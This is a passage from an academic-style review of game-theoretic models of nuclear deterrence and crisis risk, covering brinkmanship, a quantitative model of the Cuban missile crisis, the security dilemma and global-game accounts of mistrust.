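Scholars disagree about whether any of this explains the absence of nuclear war. Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn’t Occur*, argues that standard game theory wrongly predicted a war between the superpowers. In his account, von Neumann saw their rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting meant attacking. Attacking is then the better choice whatever the other side does, which fits von Neumann's certainty that war was coming.

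The usual reply is that fear of retaliation holds each side back, but Field argues that a purely self-interested victim would not retaliate. He imagines a submarine commander who learns that New York, Chicago and Los Angeles have been destroyed and is ordered to fire on Soviet cities. Firing would kill thirty million people and restore nothing that was lost. A rational attacker would foresee this and strike without fear of retaliation.

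Yet neither side struck, even when the odds looked good. In September 1961, American intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union had only four working intercontinental missiles. The Kennedy administration rejected a first-strike plan by the strategist Carl Kaysen, who estimated that five to thirteen million Americans might die. That same month, the economist Thomas Schelling ran war games for American officials and strategists, and could not provoke either team into using nuclear weapons. Field concludes that deterrence works because people have evolved inhibitions against striking first and an urge to hit back, not because they are entirely rational.

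Field also rejects explanations based on repeated games. He thinks they fit poorly when adversaries can harm each other far more than they can help each other, and when the first defection may end the game. This is a good objection for surprise attacks, since a destroyed victim cannot punish the attacker in the next round. It has less force against the trigger strategy in chicken, where a state defects by standing firm in a crisis and both states survive if the other yields. Repetition can therefore explain why states back down in crises, but not why they don't launch surprise attacks.

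*Explaining the Long Peace* (Zagare 2018) offers such an explanation while still assuming that both sides are rational. Zagare doubts that von Neumann had the prisoner's dilemma in mind, but accepts it for the sake of argument and makes one change. Both sides still choose at the same time whether to attack or wait, but a side that waits and is attacked can then decide whether to retaliate. The ranking of outcomes stays the same, with winning worth 4, peace 3, war 2 and losing 1. A side that is attacked therefore retaliates, because it prefers war to losing. Once both sides expect this, neither can expect to win by attacking.

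| Game with retaliation | Other side waits | Other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, then hit back | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Attack | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Peace is now a subgame-perfect equilibrium, since an attack brings war instead of victory. War is also one, because a side that expects an attack gets a payoff of 2 whatever it does. Zagare has in effect turned the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, but without the first-mover advantage that made the strike game dangerous. He thinks self-interested players have good reason to choose peace, which both prefer to war.

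Zagare also points out an inconsistency in Field's argument. Field calls the rivalry a prisoner's dilemma, but a player with the preferences of that game would retaliate, and a victim who would rather lose than fight has the preferences of a player in chicken. But Zagare's model works only because he assumes that states prefer nuclear war to defeat, and Field's submarine commander is a reason to doubt that. Much of the disagreement is about the word "rational". Field counts a desire for revenge as a departure from rational self-interest, whereas Zagare would treat it as one of a player's preferences and call the player rational for acting on it.

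Field's argument is too strong in any case, because an attacker would have to be almost sure that its rival would not retaliate. Suppose victory is worth 1 more than peace and nuclear war is worth 100 less. Attacking then has a higher expected value than peace only if the chance of retaliation is below 1 in 101. A government could therefore believe that its rival was probably too rational to retaliate and still have excellent reasons not to attack.

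### Perfect deterrence

The model with retaliation comes from *Perfect Deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour 2000), which sets out a broader theory as an alternative to what it calls classical deterrence theory. Classical theorists often modeled a nuclear crisis as a game of chicken, and so assumed that war is the worst outcome for both sides. Zagare and Kilgour call this assumption "not clearly justified" and point out that it assumes much of what other classical theorists set out to show. If war is always the worst outcome, no rational leader would choose to resist an attack, and every war must be an accident or an act of madness. Zagare and Kilgour don't reject the theory for that reason alone, since they judge a theory by how accurately it predicts and not by its assumptions, but they argue that it fits the evidence badly and has logical flaws. For example, the theory has trouble explaining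 deterrence, which depends on a threat that no rational leader would carry out. Zagare accuses Schelling of assuming that leaders are rational when someone is deterring them and irrational when they are deterring someone else, a combination that would let the theory explain anything.

In perfect deterrence theory, a threat must be both capable and credible. It is capable if carrying it out would leave the other side worse off than under the status quo, and credible if the side making it would rather carry it out than give in. War must therefore be bad enough to deter an attacker, but not so bad that the victim would rather surrender. Making war more destructive makes a threat more capable but less credible.

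Classical theorists see only the benefit of large nuclear arsenals. In a model by Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito, which Zagare and Kilgour take as representative, two states with large enough arsenals are in a "cone of mutual deterrence", where either could absorb a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage. Deep inside the cone, the chance of a deliberate war falls to "virtually zero", and accidents become the main danger. Some theorists concluded that a selective spread of nuclear weapons would make the world safer.

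Kugler and Zagare (1990), in *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence*, point out that this model has trouble explaining the peace before the superpowers reached the cone. Intriligator and Brito put their arrival at only around 1974, after periods in which one side or both could not deter the other. The Soviet Union also did not attack China when China's nuclear force was new and relations between the two were hostile. Kugler and Zagare say the best explanation the classical model can give for these peaceful years is luck. They argue instead that states weigh their potential gains and losses relative to each other, as they did before 1945, and that rough equality of power makes both peace and war possible. Only about half of the past occasions on which one major power overtook another led to a major war. But those cases predate nuclear weapons, and the two camps disagree about whether they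 apply to a world with them.

Perfect deterrence theory is more consistent than classical deterrence theory, but it gives less assurance of peace. When each side is unsure whether the other would retaliate, the model has some equilibria in which peace is certain and others in which someone attacks. Zagare says that deterrence can be rational without being robust, and elsewhere he has argued that it is fragile. He also leaves open the possibility that there was nothing to deter because neither superpower wanted to overturn the status quo.

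## The view that states accept some risk of disaster to win a crisis

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling answered Zagare and Kilgour's complaint about irrational threats decades before they made it. He argued that a leader cannot credibly threaten to start a suicidal war, but can credibly do something that might lead to one, which he called a "threat that leaves something to chance". If he was right, rational states that all dread nuclear war will still run some risk of it in a serious dispute to find out who will back down.

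### Threatening a risk instead of a war

Schelling illustrated this view with two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can win an argument by threatening to jump, since the jump would kill both. But Schelling wrote that "one can credibly threaten to fall off accidentally by standing near the brink", so either climber can step closer to the edge, where the ground is loose, and wait for the other to lose his nerve.

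The risk has to be greater than the opponent will accept, but no greater than the state itself will accept. Suppose that in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, nuclear war would have been a loss of 10 for each leader, accepting Soviet missiles in Cuba a loss of 2 for Kennedy, and removing them a loss of 1 for Khrushchev. Kennedy would then accept a risk of war of up to 20% to get the missiles out, and Khrushchev would accept up to 10% to keep them in. Kennedy could therefore make Khrushchev back down by creating a risk between 10% and 20%.

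In *We haven't got but one more day*, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) describe brinkmanship as "a deliberate and controlled loss of control". They add that a leader who creates a risk must be able to end it quickly once the other side complies, or the other side would gain nothing by complying. Kennedy may have had trouble doing this in the Cuban missile crisis, because General Curtis LeMay, the head of the US Air Force, still wanted to attack Cuba after Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw the missiles.

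If both leaders had known these numbers, Khrushchev could have seen that he would lose and either given in at once or never sent the missiles. In practice, neither side knows how much risk the other will bear, so each has a reason to hold out and see whether the other gives in.

### Chicken in real time

A crisis of this kind is a prolonged game of chicken, which game theorists call a war of attrition. At every moment, each side either gives in or holds on. If one gives in, the crisis ends, the winner gains W and the other side loses L. If both hold on, there is a small chance that disaster strikes and each side loses C. Otherwise the crisis continues, usually at a higher risk.

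When should a side quit? Holding on a moment longer can change the result in two ways. The rival may give in, which turns a loss into a win and is worth W + L. Or disaster may strike, which makes the loss worse by C − L. If the rival gives in at a rate k and the hazard is h, holding on is worthwhile as long as

k(W + L) ≥ h(C − L)

Suppose the rivals are evenly matched and play a mixed equilibrium, in which each gives in at the rate that makes the other indifferent, k = h(C − L)/(W + L). The chance that the crisis ends in disaster is h/(h + 2k), which works out as

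(W + L) / [(W + L) + 2(C − L)]

If winning is worth 1, losing costs 1 and war costs 10, the chance is 10%. If war costs 100, it is 1%.

The hazard h has dropped out of the formula. If both navies become more careful and the hazard halves, each side holds on for twice as long, and the total risk stays the same. In effect, each side chooses how much total risk to bear rather than how many days to wait. Nalebuff (1986), in *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence*, called this "the neutrality of escalation". It implies that changing the steps or speed of escalation may not make a crisis any safer.

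The result holds only if both sides know the hazard, the steps are small, the risk keeps accumulating until someone gives in, and neither side loses anything else by waiting. Under these conditions, the way to make crises safer is to change the stakes. A compromise that halves both the winner's prize and the loser's humiliation cuts the chance of disaster in the example from 10% to 5%.

Gradual escalation is also more dangerous than a single decision. With the same payoffs, one round of ordinary chicken ends in a crash only 1% of the time, because each side has to accept the whole risk at once. When the crisis escalates gradually, a side that has held on so far can always hold on a little longer at very little extra risk.

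This greatly affects how often catastrophe occurs in the long run. In chicken with death, a player gets 3 for winning, 1 for yielding and 0 for a crash. Suppose each round is replaced with a crisis in real time. In the mixed equilibrium, a side expects no more from holding on than from giving in at once, so being alive is worth 1/(1−d), where d is the discount factor, or 20 when d is 0.95. Losing is then worth 20 more than crashing, and winning is worth 2 more than losing, so the risk of a crash is 2/(2 + 40), or about 4.8% per crisis. The average wait for a crash is 21 crises, compared with 1,560 rounds in the original game. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is 101 instead of 39,800. The wait grows in proportion to the players' horizon rather than its square, so patience protects them much less than in the original game.

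Patient rivals could still avoid all this with the trigger strategy, but the brinkmanship models describe rivals who have no such understanding.

### When resolve is private

*Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988), by the political scientist Robert Powell, models a crisis as a series of bargaining moves between two states that are each unsure of the other's resolve. In the model, the more resolute state may lose, and greater resolve can lower both a state's chance of prevailing and its expected payoff. Powell therefore found the common summary of brinkmanship, that the more resolute side wins, misleading.

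Real-time chicken with known payoffs, which is simpler than Powell's model, shows how something like this can happen. Suppose both sides get 1 from winning and −1 from losing, while war gives one side −6 and the other −11. The side with less to lose needs little hope of victory to keep going, so in the mixed equilibrium its rival gives in slowly. The side with more to lose will stay only if its rival gives in quickly. As a result, the side with less to lose gives in first 59% of the time, the side with more to lose gives in first 29% of the time, and the remaining 12% of crises end in disaster. The same oddity made the patient side stand firm more often in chicken with death, and it is just as hard to believe of real governments.

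Powell's other results are easier to accept. Reducing misperception may destabilise a crisis, for example if a state that was holding back because its rival might be tough learns that the rival is probably weak and presses harder. Giving a potential challenger a larger stake in the status quo may not make a challenge less likely. Crises over severe conflicts of interest are less likely than crises over milder ones, presumably because states avoid starting a contest in which both would hold on for a long time. If so, the crises that occur are a poor guide to how dangerous the ones states avoided would have been.

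### Thirteen days in October

Dixit and colleagues tried to quantify the Cuban crisis. Their model has thirteen steps, one for each day from 16 October 1962, when Kennedy first saw photographs of the missile sites, to 28 October, when Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth −1. War is worth somewhere between −10 and 0 to each side, with every value equally likely, and each side knows only its own value. A side for which war is worth more than −1 would rather fight than lose, so there is a 10% chance that a given side will never give in.

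Each day has a threshold, and a side gives in if its own cost of war is above it. As the danger rises, the more fearful types drop out and the threshold falls. A side exactly at the threshold is indifferent between giving in today and holding on until tomorrow, which means that

pC = W·q/(1 − q) + L·[1 − (1 − p)(1 − q′)]

Here p is the day's risk of war if neither side gives in, and q and q′ are the chances that the rival gives in today and tomorrow. The left side is the expected cost of war. The first term on the right is the odds of winning today multiplied by the prize. The second is the cost of losing multiplied by the chance of avoiding it because war comes first or the rival gives in tomorrow. On 22 October, for instance, the threshold is 4.33 and the day's risk is 10%, so the expected cost of war is 0.43. The terms on the right are 0.17 and 0.27, which add up to the same amount apart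 from rounding.

Dixit and colleagues solved the model backward from the last day. They based the daily risks on the history, though they call them guesses. The risk starts at 1% and reaches 20% on the day the blockade began, which is the chance of war Kennedy gave that day. It climbs steeply on 26 and 27 October, when both leaders were losing control of their forces. It is 100% on 28 October because they assume the United States would have gone ahead with an invasion.

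| Date | Event | Risk of war that day if neither gives in | Threshold | Chance each side gives in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October | Kennedy's advisers first meet | 1% | 9.85 | 1.5% |
| 20 October | Advisers favour a blockade | 6% | 5.92 | 14% |
| 22 October | Kennedy announces the blockade | 10% | 4.33 | 14% |
| 24 October | The blockade begins | 20% | 2.89 | 18% |
| 26 October | Khrushchev privately offers to withdraw | 50% | 1.80 | 23% |
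| 27 October | A Soviet missile shoots down an American spy plane over Cuba | 75% | 1.42 | 21% |
| 28 October | Khrushchev gives in | 100% | 1.19 | 16% |

In the 2019 version of the paper, Dixit and colleagues put the total probability of war over the thirteen days at 58.3%, and rounded it to 60% in the abstract. In 2023 they still gave it as "near 60%".

The 58.3% figure is too high for their own model. The chance of war on a given day is that day's risk multiplied by the chance that the crisis is still going on. The calculation gives 58.3% only if it removes the crises that ended the day before because one side gave in, but treats those that ended this way earlier as still running. One side gives in before 22 October in about 69% of cases. Removing all the crises that have already ended this way lowers the model's probability of war to about 16%.

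The probability is higher for a crisis that has already lasted a while, because the sides still in it are likely to be tough and the daily risk has gone up. It is about 27% for a crisis that reaches 22 October and 57% for one that reaches 27 October. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, feared as he left the White House on the evening of the 27th that he might have seen his last sunset, and the model's estimate for that day supports his fear.

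The guesses about daily risk hardly affect the 16%. In a smooth version of the same game, where escalation has no steps and neutrality holds exactly, the probability of war is 16.5% for any schedule of rising risk. When winning is worth as much as losing costs, it depends only on m, the highest possible cost of war divided by the cost of losing:

2(m − 1 − ln m) / (m − 1)²

Dixit and colleagues set m at 10 and report that values from 5 to 20 made no substantial difference. In the smooth version, however, the probability falls from 30% when m is 5 to 9% when m is 20 and about 2% when m is 100. So whether the Cuban crisis was extremely or only somewhat dangerous depends on how much worse the leaders thought nuclear war would be than a diplomatic defeat, and ten times worse seems low.

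The model also fits the actual crisis badly. In the model, a crisis has only a one-in-1,200 chance of lasting until 28 October without a war or a concession. If neither side concedes, the daily risks add up to a 96% chance of war by the end of 27 October. A side that has still not conceded that night must consider nuclear war less than one and a half times as bad as losing. Dixit and colleagues conclude that both sides were very hard-line, but allow that both may have underestimated the danger until the last two days.

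A simpler explanation is that the model's daily risks are too high. Kennedy put the chance of war at 20%, and later at between one in three and even. He most likely meant the risk over the whole crisis, but the model uses 20% as the risk for a single day. The model also starts the contest on 16 October, but the Americans kept their discovery of the missiles secret until 22 October, so Khrushchev could hardly have been testing their nerve before then.

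The Cuban crisis also ended with concessions from both sides. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The Soviet leadership decided on 22 October not to let the crisis lead to war. Three days later it was ready to withdraw its missiles in exchange for a promise not to invade, but it kept looking for a better deal. In the model, the danger ends the day a side decides to give in, but in Cuba several of the worst incidents happened after the Soviet leaders had decided they would rather withdraw than fight.

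### Military power and the risk of escalation

So far the two sides have only chosen whether to hold on, but they can also choose how much force to use. Standard accounts of brinkmanship give the balance of military power almost no role. Powell's later model, from 2015, gives it a larger one. In this model, a challenger that uses more military power also creates more risk of nuclear escalation. The more likely the defender is to have the greater resolve, the less power the challenger uses.

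The model also formalizes the stability-instability paradox, the idea that small wars become safer to start when escalating toward nuclear war becomes more dangerous. When each increase in force raises nuclear risk by a larger amount, very violent conflicts become less likely and less violent ones more likely. It is therefore unclear whether nuclear war becomes more or less frequent in the long run, since there may be more crises with less danger in each.

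Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, asks how this risk affects conventional arming. A defender first chooses its forces, which give it a probability p of winning a conventional war. A challenger then decides whether to try to take something the defender values, and the defender decides whether to fight. If war breaks out, the hazard of a nuclear exchange is n, and the hazard of the war ending without one is α/[p(1 − p)], where α is a constant. The war takes longest to end conventionally when p is one half, because neither of two evenly matched armies can win quickly. The chance that the war turns nuclear is the first hazard divided by the sum of the two. With n at 0.1 and α at 1, this chance is 2.4% in an even war and 0.9% when one side has a 90% chance of winning.

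To deter an attack, the defender needs forces strong enough that the challenger expects war to leave it worse off, and that the defender would rather fight than give way. Nuclear risk makes war worse for both sides, so the first requirement becomes easier to meet and the second harder. The table gives an example with a prize worth 1 to each side, losses from fighting of 1.25 per unit of time, and a loss of 100 to each side from nuclear war.

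| Nuclear hazard per unit of time | Chance of winning that deters the challenger | Chance of winning at which the defender will fight | Chance of winning the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 2% | 31% | 69% | 69% |
| 10% | 9% | 91% | 91% |

A small nuclear risk lets the defender manage with weaker conventional forces, but a larger one makes it arm more than it would if nuclear weapons did not exist. Schram thinks this helps explain why the Eisenhower administration found it so hard to replace soldiers with nuclear weapons, and why both alliances in the Cold War spent so much on conventional forces.

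Schram also expects wars in the nuclear era to be rarer but sometimes more aggressive, because a quick victory leaves less time for something to go wrong. He cites the Soviet Union's crushing of the Hungarian uprising in 1956 and India's actions in Kashmir in 2019. Both fit the theory, but they are weak evidence for it because speed also has ordinary military advantages. The model also assumes that shorter wars are safer. Schram leaves to future research the cases where a heavy first blow or a rushed decision makes nuclear escalation more likely.

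Nuclear superiority might also matter, since a state that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war can accept more risk of one. Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, attribute to Matthew Kroenig a version of this argument in which the state with the better arsenal tries to protect itself from retaliation before attacking. They reply that the arsenal may not be good enough to do this, and that the other state may act first when it sees the threat.

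### From one crisis to a century of crises

If two nuclear states have one serious crisis every ten years, and each crisis carries a 5% risk of nuclear war, their chance of avoiding war for a century is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The 5% risk is close to the 4.8% in real-time chicken with a discount factor of 0.95. The chance that war has occurred reaches one half after about 135 years, and the average wait for war is 200 years.

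| Risk per crisis | Chance of nuclear war within a century | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 3,500 years |
| 1% | 10% | 690 years |
| 5% | 40% | 135 years |
| 16% | 83% | 40 years |
| 58% | More than 99.9% | 8 years |

The correction to the Cuban figure matters, but even a 16% risk would make nuclear war likely within a lifetime if every decade brought a crisis like the one in the model. However, there is no reason to think that Cuba was typical, since people study it because it was so frightening.

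Like Jackson and Morelli's model, brinkmanship theory gives rational leaders a reason to keep taking the risk that Hellman compares to Russian roulette. In these models, the risk does not fall from one crisis to the next as long as the stakes and the uncertainty stay the same, so war is certain eventually. The models are less informative about how often crises occur. If halving the risk per crisis made leaders feel safe enough to start twice as many, the long-run danger would be almost unchanged.

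### Chance and choice

In the models above, disaster simply happens to the two sides if they wait long enough. Pauly and McDermott object that, unless someone has built an automatic doomsday machine, a nuclear war begins only when a person decides to launch. Even after an accident, a leader still has to choose what to do. They criticise Powell's earlier work for using an "autonomous" risk that rises merely because the crisis goes on. They compare the brink to a series of ledges, where a climber who slips may land a little lower, hurt but still able to decide whether to climb back.

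They argue that a rival who still has a choice is frightening because people under extreme stress are unpredictable. A leader may panic, want revenge for a humiliation or misread a false alarm, and may also have given subordinates the power to act alone. Each side knows this about the other, and its fear of an irrational decision makes the threat effective.

One incident in the Cuban crisis shows how chance and choice can work together. On 27 October, American ships were tracking a Soviet submarine, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Dixit and colleagues relay a recent account in which the submarine had surfaced and the two crews were signalling to each other when American aircraft dropped flares to take photographs. The captain thought he was under attack and ordered the crew to dive and prepare the torpedo. A signalman with a searchlight was stuck in the hatchway, which delayed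 another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, from going below. Because of this lucky delay, Arkhipov saw the American captain's apology. He chose to pass it on, and the submarine's captain chose to cancel the order.

This criticism could imply either more or less risk than the models do. Leaders who can stop after an accident have strong reasons to stop. When LeMay sent bombers beyond their usual turning points toward Soviet airspace without Kennedy's knowledge, Khrushchev only protested. But Pauly and McDermott cite evidence that people at the top of hierarchies overestimate their control over events and how firmly their adversaries control their own side. In 1962 the analyst Daniel Ellsberg and his superiors put the chance of war at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. He later decided that the much higher estimates of more senior officials had been correct, because he hadn't known how much control the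 leaders were losing.

Escalation is no longer neutral when states make such mistakes. In the example, the payoffs are 1 for winning, -1 for losing and -10 for war. If both sides think the hazard is half its true level, each gives in half as fast as it would if it knew the real hazard, and the chance of disaster rises from 10% to about 18%. Safer procedures would lower that chance if leaders did not notice them, but could raise it if leaders trusted them too much.

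Joshua Rovner, a political scientist, goes further in a published discussion of the article (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), suggesting that such threats may neither win concessions nor cause escalation. The war in Ukraine partly supports this, since the United States did not give in to Russia's nuclear threats or answer them with its own. Pauly and McDermott reply that the net effect of such threats is still unclear. If Rovner is right, the risk in a crisis comes mainly from any fighting and alerts, and the threats add little.

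But leaders who keep control do not always use it to keep the peace. In the same discussion, Jacques Hymans recalls the historian Marc Trachtenberg's argument that the First World War was not caused by statesmen losing control of events. Trachtenberg thought that, after weeks of exhausting negotiation, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, could still have acted to prevent war but chose to let events take their course.

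## The view that mistrust is the main danger

In brinkmanship, the two sides are fighting over something. Many scholars of war think that states can also destroy each other when both want only to be left alone. This situation is a stag hunt, and the danger is that fear drives both sides to attack.

### The security dilemma

The standard account is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis. The dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its imports, but that navy could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. When Germany built a fleet, the British saw a threat of invasion. Jervis says they were partly right but overlooked the threat their own ships already posed to Germany.

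Jervis asks, "why are we not all dead?" Part of his answer is that states are harder to kill than people. A state that can survive the first blow can wait and see what its rival does instead of acting on the first ambiguous sign of danger. The rest depends on whether the available weapons make attacking easier than defending, and whether other states can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence. The table gives his nuclear examples.

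| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons look alike | Vulnerable missiles with several warheads each: strong pressure to strike first | Well-protected land missiles with one warhead each: some mutual fear, but little reason to strike first |
| Weapons look different | Missile submarines that the other side can find: attack is possible, but preparations give warning | Missile submarines that nobody can find: the safest case |

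Leaders' beliefs about their weapons can matter more than the truth. In 1914 most governments thought that attack had the advantage, so they hurried to mobilise first. The fighting soon showed that trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. In the 1950s leaders made the opposite mistake and underestimated the advantage of striking first. American and Soviet bombers and missiles were vulnerable to a surprise attack, and Jervis thinks the decade would have been more dangerous if leaders had fully understood this.

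### Whether fear can feed on itself

Suppose a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether a small temptation to strike first could grow in this way until two rational states went to war.

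His first model, reprinted in *The strategy of conflict* (Schelling 1980), suggests that it could not. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being caught by surprise −0.5. Each side also has a known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through madness or a mistake. If this chance is 20% for both, each still does better by holding back. Both can see this, so fear doesn't raise either side's chance of attacking above the original 20%. If the chance is above 50% for one side, its rival will attack in self-defence, the first side will see this coming, and both will attack for certain.

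The model implies that a state can benefit from making itself less able to surprise its rival. Schelling compares two such states to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

Fear can grow gradually if the two sides rely on warning systems. A warning system can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm, and for a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A state that becomes more afraid of attack will reasonably accept more false alarms. But a false alarm may cause it to attack, so its rival has more to fear and adjusts its own system in the same way.

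Suppose each side's chance of attacking is 1% plus m times the other side's chance. Both chances then settle at 1%/(1−m), which is 2% when m is 0.5 and 10% when m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, they never settle at a low level. Schelling points out that the effect can also reverse, because a very alert rival is hard to surprise. This makes attacking it by mistake more damaging, which may be a reason to accept fewer false alarms.

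### How a small doubt can rule out peace

Both sides see the same payoffs in Schelling's first model, but each sees them slightly differently in a global game, a type of model that economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme helped develop in the early 1990s. This creates strategic risk, the danger that the other side will act unexpectedly because it sees the situation differently.

The strike game can show how a global game works. In the strike game, a side that is going to be attacked loses 1 more by waiting than by striking. Let c be the loss from striking a peaceful rival, which was 2 in the original game. Now suppose that c could be any number, and each side has only a private estimate of it that may be off by up to 0.1 in either direction.

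A side whose estimate is below −0.1 knows that c is negative, so it strikes whatever it expects its rival to do. If a side's estimate is just above −0.1, its rival's estimate is about equally likely to be higher or lower, so there is about an even chance that the rival will strike. If the rival does strike, this side ends up 1 worse off by waiting than by striking, and it loses nothing by striking a peaceful rival, so it strikes too.

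But that means a side with a slightly higher estimate faces the same problem, and so on up the scale. The process stops at the estimate where waiting and striking are equally good. A side at this point loses 1 by waiting if its rival strikes, and loses c by striking if its rival waits, and it thinks the two are equally likely. The cut-off is therefore at about c = 1. (It is 0.97 with errors of up to 0.1, if no value of c is more likely than another beforehand, and approaches 1 as the errors shrink.)

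When c is between 0 and 1, both sides prefer peace, yet both attack. Suppose that c is 0.5, that the two sides' estimates of it can differ by up to 0.2, and that one side's estimate is 0.45. This side knows that its rival's estimate is at least 0.25, so it knows that the rival prefers peace too. But a rival with an estimate of 0.25 would have to allow for the first side having an estimate of 0.05, and a side with an estimate of 0.05 would have to allow for a rival at −0.15, who would attack no matter what. Three steps of "he thinks I think" therefore lead from two peaceful states to a certain attack. With smaller errors the chain has more steps but still ends in an attack.

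If both sides knew c exactly, peace could be an equilibrium whenever c was above 0. If they are even slightly unsure of c, it has to be above 1, which is also where peace becomes risk-dominant. In the original strike game c is 2, so peace can still be an equilibrium when they are slightly unsure.

In a standard global game, there are also conditions in which waiting is best even if the other side is certain to attack. The same reasoning then works down from the top of the scale as well, leaving only one equilibrium. The strike game has no such conditions, so mutual attack is always an equilibrium, and the cut-off describes the most peaceful equilibrium.

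### Greed, fear and weapons

*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) applies this reasoning to an exit game, a repeated game that ends for good at the first attack. In each round, the two sides decide simultaneously whether to attack. If neither does, each gets a payoff of b and they play again. If either attacks, they receive final payoffs that represent the whole war that follows. A side gets F if it attacks a peaceful rival, W if both attack, and S if only its rival attacks. F is the highest of the three and S is the lowest.

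Each side has two motives for attacking. The predatory motive, F − b/(1−d), where d is the discount factor, is what it would gain by attacking a rival sure to stay peaceful. The preemptive motive, W − S, is what it would gain by attacking a rival sure to attack.

Under complete information, where both sides know all the payoffs, only the predatory motive matters. Peace can last for ever if b/(1−d) is at least F. The preemptive motive has no effect, because in a peaceful equilibrium nobody expects an attack. But if each side sees a slightly different value of b, peace between two equal sides requires that

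b/(1−d) − F > W − S

The left side is what a state loses by attacking a peaceful rival, and the right side is what it loses by waiting when the rival is aggressive. In the strike game, this condition is c > 1. The preemptive motive matters even when what the two sides see differs by a vanishingly small amount.

More weapons on both sides make war worse for everyone, so F, W and S all fall. A lower F always makes peace easier to keep under complete information, but under strategic risk, more weapons can make peace harder to keep if they hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than they hurt the attacker. The table uses invented payoffs, with permanent peace worth 20.

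| Weapons | F | W | S | Loss from attacking a peaceful rival | Loss from waiting for an attacker | Under strategic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spears | 16 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 | Peace is possible |
| Machine guns | 14 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 7 | War |
| Nuclear weapons | −50 | −52 | −53 | 70 | 1 | Peace is possible |

Chassang and Padro i Miquel think this may explain why most scholars credit nuclear weapons with keeping the superpowers from fighting directly, but blame the spread of semi-automatic weapons for fuelling civil wars in Africa. The result for nuclear weapons depends on the assumption that a state gains least from attacking at the same time as its rival, rather than being caught by surprise, when both arsenals are very large. This assumption is reasonable if both sides would be destroyed in any case. If a surprise attack could disarm the victim, nuclear weapons might make war more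 likely, as semi-automatic weapons are thought to have done in Africa.

Unequal strength can also help keep the peace. When the sides are unequal, peace requires that the product of the two sides' losses from attacking a peaceful rival exceed the product of their losses from waiting for an attacker. Two equal sides with machine guns fight, because the first product is 6 × 6 = 36 and the second is 7 × 7 = 49.

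Suppose that one side is much stronger. It would lose only 3 by attacking a peaceful rival, and only 2 by waiting for a surprise attack, because such an attack would do it little harm. The weak side would lose 16 by attacking a peaceful rival, but only 1 by waiting for an attacker, because it would be beaten either way. The product of the two sides' losses from attacking is now 48, the product of their losses from waiting is 2, and peace is possible. Under complete information, unequal strength would only do harm, by making the strong side more tempted to attack. Even under strategic risk, the weak side must keep enough weapons that the strong side would be worse off conquering it than leaving it alone.

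Similarly, a promise to send peacekeepers after a delay makes war more likely under complete information, because it spares the attacker some losses, but under strategic risk it can help prevent war by making a surprise attack less terrible for the victim. The promise works best in wars where the victim's position would otherwise keep getting worse.

### How long the peace lasts

If the payoff from peace hardly varies, the most peaceful way of playing this model leads to either lasting peace or immediate war. For peace to hold for a while and then end in war, some rounds have to be worse than others. Suppose that for the two sides with spears, a round of peace is normally worth 1, but an occasional crisis makes it worth −3. With a discount factor of 0.95, a crisis this bad leads to war.

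If 1% of rounds bring a crisis, peace lasts about 100 rounds on average. If 2% do, it lasts about 50 under complete information, but under strategic risk the two sides fight in the first round. The prospect of a later war makes the future less valuable, so each side has less to lose by attacking now and knows the same is true of the other. Once crises come in more than about 1.3% of rounds, the two sides fight even in an ordinary round.

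The model therefore suggests that a small change in conditions could make a fairly safe rivalry extremely dangerous. Below the tipping point, the hazard is the chance of a bad enough crisis.

### Learning, traps and cycles

Two states that survive a conflict may learn something about each other. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, study when this leads to peace. They define mistrust as a state's uncertainty about its adversary's preferences or capabilities, and misperception as imperfect observation of the adversary's actions. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the adversary has seen, or how much it trusts the state in return. For example, most Americans thought a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, was consistent with the status quo, while China saw it as a serious escalation.

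In their version of the security dilemma, each side is either a normal type, which prefers peace if the other is peaceful, or a bad type, which always attacks. If both sides move at the same time, peace is possible only if each thinks the other is unlikely enough to be bad. With Schelling's payoffs, the limit on that probability is 50%. Suspicion of just one side is enough to ruin the peace, because its rival will attack out of fear and the suspected side, expecting this, will attack too.

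Taking turns can help, because the side that moves first can show that it is peaceful. If its peaceful moves look hostile only 1% of the time, it will act peacefully as long as it thinks the other side is less than 66% likely to be bad. Below that limit, mutual attack is not an equilibrium, although it always is when the two sides move at once.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky then repeat this game, with the two sides taking turns to move first. They assume each side cares only about the current round. Suppose both sides are normal, but each starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the other is bad. The outcome depends on who notices the misperceptions.

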